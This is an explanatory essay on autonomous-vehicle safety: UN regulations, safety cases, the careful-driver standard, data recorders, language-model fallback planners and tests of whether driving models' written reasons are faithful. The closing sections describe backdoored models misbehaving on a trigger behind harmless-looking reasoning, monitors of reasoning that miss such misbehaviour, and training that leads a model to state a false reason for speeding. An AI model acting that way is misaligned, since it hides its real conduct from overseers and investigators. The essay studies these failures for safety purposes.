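- **A safety case.** Its evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads.
- **Credible simulators.** A late amendment on GlobalAutoRegs has manufacturers document what each set of simulation tools covers and where its limits are.
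- **Reporting after deployment.** Manufacturers report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where necessary, and submit safety data every year.

The rules also assume that a vehicle's software does not keep learning while it drives. This at least prevents the audited behaviour from changing between updates.

Consumer Reports worries that without independent evaluation a safety case will become a "documentation exercise". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages. Both could easily be right. The draft left open whether the independent reviewer must come from outside the company. Given Cruise's briefings to officials, an outsider seems preferable. The UK has since found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment, and some assessments have no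 matching requirement.

### A safety case for heavy smoke

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), shows what such an argument might look like. It makes safety outside the defined operating context a separate claim. Developers show that the system recognises the boundary of that context, define a strategy for minimising risk beyond it, and demonstrate that the strategy works.

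Suppose that a robotaxi's operating context excludes smoke so thick that the car can see less than 100 feet ahead. This invented safety case could apply to a scene like the one the Zoox robotaxi drove into:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises that it cannot see far enough | 300 varied encounters with smoke and no misses | Test smoke that differs from real smoke |
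| It slows until it can stop within the distance it can see | Braking calculations and track tests | A wet or oily road |
| It stops or backs out without blocking fire crews | Simulations designed with firefighters | Traffic behind the car |
| It stays safe until someone moves it | Drills with remote staff | A large fire that stops many cars at once |

By the calculation used earlier, 300 encounters without a miss would put the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, if the encounters were representative. The second claim allows a more exact argument. If the car takes $t$ seconds to react and then brakes at a rate $a$, it can stop within a distance $d$ only if its speed $v$ satisfies

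$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \leq d.$$

A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 96 feet to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 13 feet per second squared. If only 50 feet of road is visible, it has to slow to about 20 mph to be able to stop within that distance.

The first claim is about how far the car can see and does not mention smoke, so the same argument could cover dust, steam or a snow squall if the evidence covers them too. Describing the effect instead of the cause lets a safety case cover some events that nobody listed, though it would not help with a bridge that looks normal but has lost its supports.

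The fourth claim needs evidence about the whole fleet. SACE focuses on individual systems, so a developer who followed it closely could still miss the kind of queue that formed in San Francisco. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that someone has already supplied an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe". In the UN rules, the careful driver has to serve as that definition.

### Is a careful driver a good standard?

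The standard applies to situations that no rule mentions, such as a light aircraft coming down on the motorway. A careful driver would brake and leave it room, so a regulator could fault a car that did not.

Careful drivers don't all act the same way, though. At a dark junction, one may edge forward while another waits for a gap. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a "general concept", and manufacturers have to explain how they apply it. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver or with a description of good behaviour, with no presumption that either approach is better. Two companies could therefore hold their cars to different standards in the same emergency and both comply.

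The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would prefer to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until someone can measure the human benchmark. That standard requires someone to decide which risks are unreasonable. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, propose criteria for this decision, based on a review of the remaining risk before each new deployment. They work for Waymo, so these are a developer's criteria for approving its own cars.

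The comparison with humans is hardest where it matters most for unanticipated emergencies. Suppose that careful drivers crash in 20% of their encounters with some rare hazard. A fleet that got through 14 such encounters without a crash would have good evidence that it does better, since $0.8^{14} \approx 0.04$. But first someone has to establish the 20%. Estimating it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about

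$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

encounters involving careful drivers. Police records are a poor source for these because they mostly include the people who crashed and leave out those who avoided it. Using them would make human drivers look worse than they are and set the standard too low.

Machines also fail in ways that people do not. A careful driver who had just run someone over would be very unlikely to set off again at once, as the Cruise robotaxi did. Hundreds of human drivers also don't stop at junctions because they are all waiting for the same 70 people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a like-for-like human baseline is hard to construct, and that a fall in total risk can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. For example, a fleet could protect its passengers better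 while injuring more pedestrians.

The human standard can also be too lenient. Exponent calculated that the Cruise robotaxi had time to prevent its first impact with the pedestrian, but that a human driver would not have had time. The robotaxi would therefore pass a careful-driver test for that impact.

Defenders of the rules can fairly reply to several of these points that the human driver is only a minimum. A vehicle that matches a careful human driver must still be free of unreasonable risk, which can cover failures specific to machines and collisions that only a machine could avoid. Defenders can also point out that courts have long judged whether human drivers took reasonable care without using a numerical threshold. That is only partly reassuring, because a court decides after a crash, whereas an authority approving a vehicle has to decide beforehand. Consumer Reports sensibly accepts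 the human comparison as a foundation but wants objective criteria for applying it.

### What the recorder has to store

The rules legally require some of the data needed to explain an accident. Sandhu and colleagues describe detailed logging requirements meant to help establish responsibility. The final amendments proposed for the global regulation, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, require recording images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

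Counted from first contact, such a recording of the Cruise accident would have included the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and most of the dragging, but it would have ended 1.8 seconds before the robotaxi came to rest on her legs. Fourteen seconds of images would also show little about a car that had waited at a dark junction for several minutes.

Other proposals go further towards recording why a system acted as it did. IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard from 2021, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5. It has separate scales for users, accident investigators, expert witnesses and other groups, because they need different explanations. In 2017, the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that would continuously record a robot's internal decisions as well as its sensor readings.

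The difference matters because images of the Cruise robotaxi would show it pulling over with a person underneath, but not why. An ethical black box could have stored the software's mistaken classification of the impact and the rule it triggered. Investigators would still have needed the sensor data to understand why the software misclassified the impact.

Some newer vehicles may have no such classification to store, because a single AI model does the whole driving task, from interpreting sensor data to deciding what to do. In October 2026, Japan told the UN drafters that these *end-to-end* systems offer limited visibility into their decisions, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce what a system did or find the root cause of an accident. It proposed that the drafters consider specific requirements for them. Without such requirements, a manufacturer might store everything the rules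 require and still be unable to explain why its car acted as it did.

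## Language and vision models in unfamiliar scenes

Under the UN rules, a vehicle should behave like a careful driver even in situations that nobody listed, but manufacturers must work out how to achieve this. One approach is to use a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text, or a *vision-language model*, which also takes images. Such a model has learned something about burning buildings, diving flags and police tape from what people have written about them, so engineers do not have to write a rule for each. However, these models can be slow, and nobody can prove beforehand what they will output.

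*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system designed to work around both problems. One example is a delivery drone whose landing site is covered in burning debris. The drone's ordinary software could still land there because it has no concept of fire.

### A fast detector and a slow language model

AESOP first checks only whether the scene is unusual. An object detector turns the camera image into a short description, such as "a drone on the red box". A small language model converts this into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. The system then compares the new embedding $e$ with the embeddings $e_i$ of scenes in which the drone has flown safely. The simplest anomaly score is

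$$s(e) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e}{\|e_i\|\,\|e\|}.$$

The fraction is close to 1 when two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, so a scene that resembles something in the drone's past gets a low score. The detector flags any scene that scores higher than 95% of the stored scenes do when compared with one another, so about one ordinary scene in 20 will set it off. The whole check takes about a twentieth of a second on a computer small enough for a drone to carry.

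When the detector flags a scene, a larger language model receives the description and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field. It either picks one or lets the drone continue. In one test flight, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the detector, and the model correctly let the drone land. In another, a second drone was already on the landing spot, and the model sent the first one elsewhere. The model's decision step took 3.1 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4.

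### Keeping the fallbacks reachable

The drone keeps moving while it waits for the answer, and it could fly past the field. AESOP's planner therefore works out a route to each fallback and requires all the routes to begin in the same way. Let $u^i_{t+k}$ be the control command $k$ steps from now on the route to fallback $i$, and suppose that the language model takes at most $K$ steps to answer. The constraint is

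$$u^i_{t+k} = u^j_{t+k} \quad \text{for all fallbacks } i, j \text{ and } 0 \leq k < K.$$

Each route must also end inside its own fallback region within a planning horizon of $T$ steps, which is longer than $K$. As soon as the detector flags a scene, the drone follows the shared part of the routes. The routes separate only after the answer is due, so every fallback on the list remains available until then.

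Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres before a lay-by, and the language model needs three seconds to decide whether the car should pull in or drive on. At constant speed, the car would reach the lay-by just as the answer arrived, going too fast to turn in. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it covers 42 metres in that time and slows to 8 metres per second, so it can still do either. The constraint that both options stay open therefore makes the car slow down when it is unsure, without a separate rule.

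Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can find such routes at the start, the drone always stays within its physical limits and has at least one fallback. If the language model chooses a fallback, the drone reaches it within $T+1$ steps of the alarm. The method is a form of runtime assurance with several fallbacks instead of one. The proof assumes that the drone moves as its equations predict, that the fallback regions are safe, and that the language model's answer arrives within $K$ steps.

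In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time. An earlier method that ignored the delay succeeded in 23%, and one that started planning only after the danger was known succeeded in 15%. However, the simulations assumed that an answer would take at most 1.5 seconds. In the hardware measurements, GPT-4 took more than 12 times as long on average. At its typical simulated speed of 2.5 metres per second, the drone would have flown about 47 metres in that time. A designer can choose a larger $K$, but the drone must then fly more slowly or stay closer to its fallbacks.

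The 100% figure also measures only whether the drone reached the fallback that the language model picked, so if the model picked the wrong place, landing there would still count as a success.

### How often the language model is right

No proof covers the language model's choice, so researchers have to test it on examples. Sinha and colleagues wrote unusual scenes for an air taxi, some dangerous and some harmless, and asked several models whether to use a fallback.

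| Model | Dangerous scenes caught | Harmless scenes that triggered a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, told to reason first | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, told to reason first | 89% | 10% |

Telling GPT-4 to assess each object before answering made it catch many more dangers. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 Turbo miss more of them, although it also cut the false alarms. The wording of the prompt is therefore part of the safety system, and a change to the prompt or the model calls for new tests. (Both models are now old, and current ones would very likely do better.)

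In a separate driving simulation, the best text-based detector caught 95% of the unusual scenes and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary ones when given a perfect list of the objects in view. For a rough estimate of how the two stages perform together, suppose that GPT-4's better results apply to the scenes this detector flags, and that the two stages make mistakes independently. The system then catches $0.95 \times 0.89$, or about 85%, of the dangerous scenes, and uses a needless fallback in $0.05 \times 0.10$, or 0.5%, of the ordinary ones. If one scene in 10,000 is dangerous, about 98% of all fallbacks will be false alarms. That may be acceptable for a drone that hovers for a few seconds, but not for a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane.

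False alarms can also increase sharply in a new place. One version of the detector compared camera images directly, without first turning them into descriptions. When its stored images no longer came from the routes used in the test, its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 57%, because harmless differences in scenery looked as unusual as hazards. A robotaxi company moving into a new city could easily have this problem.

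If the language model runs in a remote data centre, the vehicle could also get stuck waiting for a response. A blackout could cut the connection or cause hundreds of cars to query the model at once, creating a queue like the one in San Francisco, although computers are easier to add than trained staff.

### Preparing the answer before the alarm

AESOP can choose only among predefined fallbacks, and these can be unsafe in some situations, such as landing in a car park when people are standing in it. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FORTRESS, a system that does the slow reasoning in advance.

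During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for places that match a general description, such as "empty flat roofs", and marks them in the camera image. Another model lists dangers that might arise in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature". Each query takes about 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, a planner looks for a route to one of the marked places that avoids physical obstacles and anything whose description is too close to a listed danger. Planning takes about 1.3 seconds.

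Comparing whole descriptions can reveal a danger that no single object presents. For a robot exploring a building site, a ladder and a person are each harmless, but "person on a ladder" is close to "worker injury".

FORTRESS's accuracy depends heavily on which embedding model makes the comparison. On data from a real walking robot, the best of three embedding models caught 82% of the unsafe descriptions with 2% false alarms, while the other two caught 59% and 51%. The reasoning model o4-mini, when asked about each description, caught all the unsafe ones, but with 30% false alarms. FORTRESS is much faster than o4-mini, but on this evidence it isn't clearly better at recognising danger.

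Ganai and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the drone will follow its planned route closely enough to avoid the regions marked as unsafe. As with AESOP, the proof assumes that the marking is correct. If the system has not recognised that a roof is on fire, the drone can land on it without contradicting the proof.

### Choosing a fallback for a ship

Draft international rules for autonomous ships require a vessel to detect when it has left its operational design domain, enter a predefined fallback, and notify an operator who can take control at any time. The operator may need 20 seconds or more to take over. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model to choose what the vessel does in the meantime.

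The software draws numbered paths on the camera image, all of them on open water, and the model picks one or keeps the vessel where it is. This limits the harm a bad answer can do, because the model cannot invent its own manoeuvre, but it can still pick a path that goes too close to a diver.

The test used 40 harbour scenes containing fires, diving flags, people in the water or improvised signs. For each scene, at least 11 people marked the paths they considered acceptable. The best model, a version of GPT-5, chose an acceptable option in 68% of the scenes, compared with 50% for always taking the path furthest to the right and 45% for staying put. With so few scenes, the model's 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 80%, so its advantage over the simple rules is uncertain. The model took about 16 seconds to answer. In the sea trials, a setting that allowed more reasoning took about 30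 seconds, by which time an operator might already have taken over.

In a simulation of the fire scenes at one knot, the chosen action left the vessel on average 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute, whereas keeping to its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer.

Small diving flags were the hardest to recognise. Some answers included advice to slow down or keep clear but did not identify the flag. An operator who read this advice could reasonably assume that the system had detected divers in the water, and might steer towards them after taking over.

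### Finding hazards at the design stage

Language models could also propose hazards before anyone deploys the system. Ganai and colleagues asked several models to list up to 50 ways in which a drone's flight could become unsafe. As the lists grew, FORTRESS generally got better at telling safe descriptions from unsafe ones, then levelled off, so irrelevant dangers in the longer lists did not overwhelm it. With some embedding models, it did better using the generated lists than using one written by people. But the test scenes were also invented, so the results show only that language models can anticipate dangers someone else has imagined, and the levelling off does not mean that the lists were complete.

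A more structured method comes from Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method for Autonomous Systems*. Designers describe each interaction in a system as control, influence or "appreciation", which means coping with something one cannot affect. They then make four changes in turn:

1. Change the type of interaction.
2. Reverse its direction.
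3. Change its effect, for example from helpful to obstructive.
4. Change all of these together.

After each change, the designers try to think of a situation in which the altered description would be true. For example, collision-avoidance software is supposed to influence a pilot by giving advice. If they change "influence" to "control", they may think of a pilot under stress who follows the software without question.

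Al-Shareefy and colleagues borrowed the format of step-by-step prompts for language models, but they wrote their prompts for human designers and do not report giving them to a model. Their case study is a drone that patrols a railway and may face laser attacks. They list five interactions, which would give 20 scenarios, and work through one change to one interaction in detail. This illustrates the method but does not show that it finds more hazards than existing methods.

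A language model could answer such prompts thousands of times at little cost, but engineers would still have to decide which answers matter and what the system should do about them.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some developers build language into the driving software instead of consulting a language model only when something looks odd. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses a single model, of a type researchers call a *vision-language-action model*. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short reason for its next move, such as moving right to avoid construction barriers, and then generates a path for about the next six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run continuously.

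NVIDIA compared its model, which writes reasons for its driving, with a version that generated only paths. Each produced six possible paths, and NVIDIA measured the average distance between the closest one and the path the car had actually taken. Writing reasons reduced this distance by about 5% in a general test and about 12% in difficult scenes, where it fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres.

NVIDIA also had the models drive in 75 difficult 20-second simulated scenarios. The version with reasons left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the version without. It had a close encounter with another road user in 3%, compared with 4%, but the margins of error were two to three percentage points, so this difference could easily be chance. The improvement is useful, but a car that leaves the road in one hard scenario out of nine is not ready to drive alone. The simulated traffic also followed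 recorded paths and did not react to the car, while the outcome of an emergency often depends on how other people react.

Waymo uses language and vision models as one part of a larger system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model for understanding rare situations. Waymo trained the slower model using Google's Gemini. Waymo (2026) was still describing this "thinking fast and slow" design in August 2026. A diagram in Waymo slides lists written rationales among the slower model's outputs.

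Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has spent more than 15 years on its own approach, so it has an obvious interest in saying there is no shortcut. But the misread diving flags are a reason to take his warning seriously.

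### Are the written reasons the real ones?

Unlike a rational agent's beliefs and plans, a driving model's written reasons might not determine what it does. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, points out that some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual information, without making the path depend on the text. Written reasons therefore might not solve the problem that Japan raised about end-to-end systems, because an investigator could read them and still not know why the car acted as it did.

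In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves performance from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. A model could drive better because it learned to write reasons, and still write a misleading reason for a particular manoeuvre.

One way to test faithfulness is to keep the scene the same and change the reason. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and measured how far the path moved. Any rewording might move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

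Changing the meaning of a model's written reasons had the most consistent effect on Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, but it moved the path only 14% to 19% as much as blanking out the cameras. For two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, the average was about 3%. Deleting their reasons or replacing them with meaningless filler had a larger effect, about 16%, so the presence of some text mattered more in these two models than its meaning.

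*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found even less influence. In its tests, models were given reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, but they produced nearly identical paths. It found no measurable influence of the reasons in Alpamayo-1.5. The two studies may disagree about this model because they used different methods, but both found that the camera images mattered far more than the model's written reasons.

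Text that has only a weak effect on the car's path is a poor explanation of that path, but the weak effect is not necessarily bad for safety. If a model writes "accelerate" with a pedestrian in front of the car, it is better if the text does not change the path.

A second kind of test changes the scene and lets the model write a new reason. Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. Encouragingly, the new reasons no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always match the new reason.

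The models were also tested without any edits to see whether they went in the direction they wrote down. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), about as often as expected from a coin toss. This may partly result from measuring direction by the side on which the path ended, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right.

In one of the two datasets, AutoVLA's path matched its written reasoning in 187 of 202 scenes (93%). Yet changing that reasoning hardly affected the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could easily account for both the text and the path. A model's stated reason can therefore match its action almost every time without having caused it.

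### What training does to the reasons

Developers can train a model to write reasons that match its actions, but they have to reward that match directly. When NVIDIA rewarded an early version of Alpamayo-R1 only for the quality of its reasons, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their consistency with the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a reward for consistency raised consistency to 0.85. But AutoVLA shows that consistent reasons are not necessarily faithful, and a model could earn this reward by learning to write whatever fits the path.

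Gammelli and Pavone trained a planner for faithfulness and made fairly small gains. By their measure, it was 4% more faithful than one trained with the best existing alignment method and 18% more faithful than one trained only to reduce errors in its path.

A monitor could also check the reasons against the path while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the reason usually refers to things in the scene, such as a truck to pass on the left, while the path is just a list of coordinates. A monitor that solved this problem could catch a path that contradicts its reason, but not a false reason that happens to fit the path.

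General-purpose language models have the same problem. *Drive the Thoughts* cites research in which models secretly trained to misbehave in response to a trigger did so while writing harmless-looking reasoning. In other research, monitors that read a model's reasoning were much worse at detecting changes in behaviour that were induced indirectly than changes the model was explicitly told to make.

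Developers could also accidentally make a driving model's stated reasons less informative. Suppose a model sometimes writes that it is speeding up to get through an amber light, and its developers penalise that sentence. The model might stop speeding up, or it might keep speeding up and write that it is keeping pace with traffic. In either case, anyone who judged the training by reading the stated reasons would think it had worked.

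After an accident, investigators could apply the scene-editing test themselves. They could remove the pedestrian from the recorded images, rerun the model and see whether the path changes. The result would be better evidence of what influenced the car than anything the model wrote. They would need the exact version of the software and every input the model received, not only the camera images.
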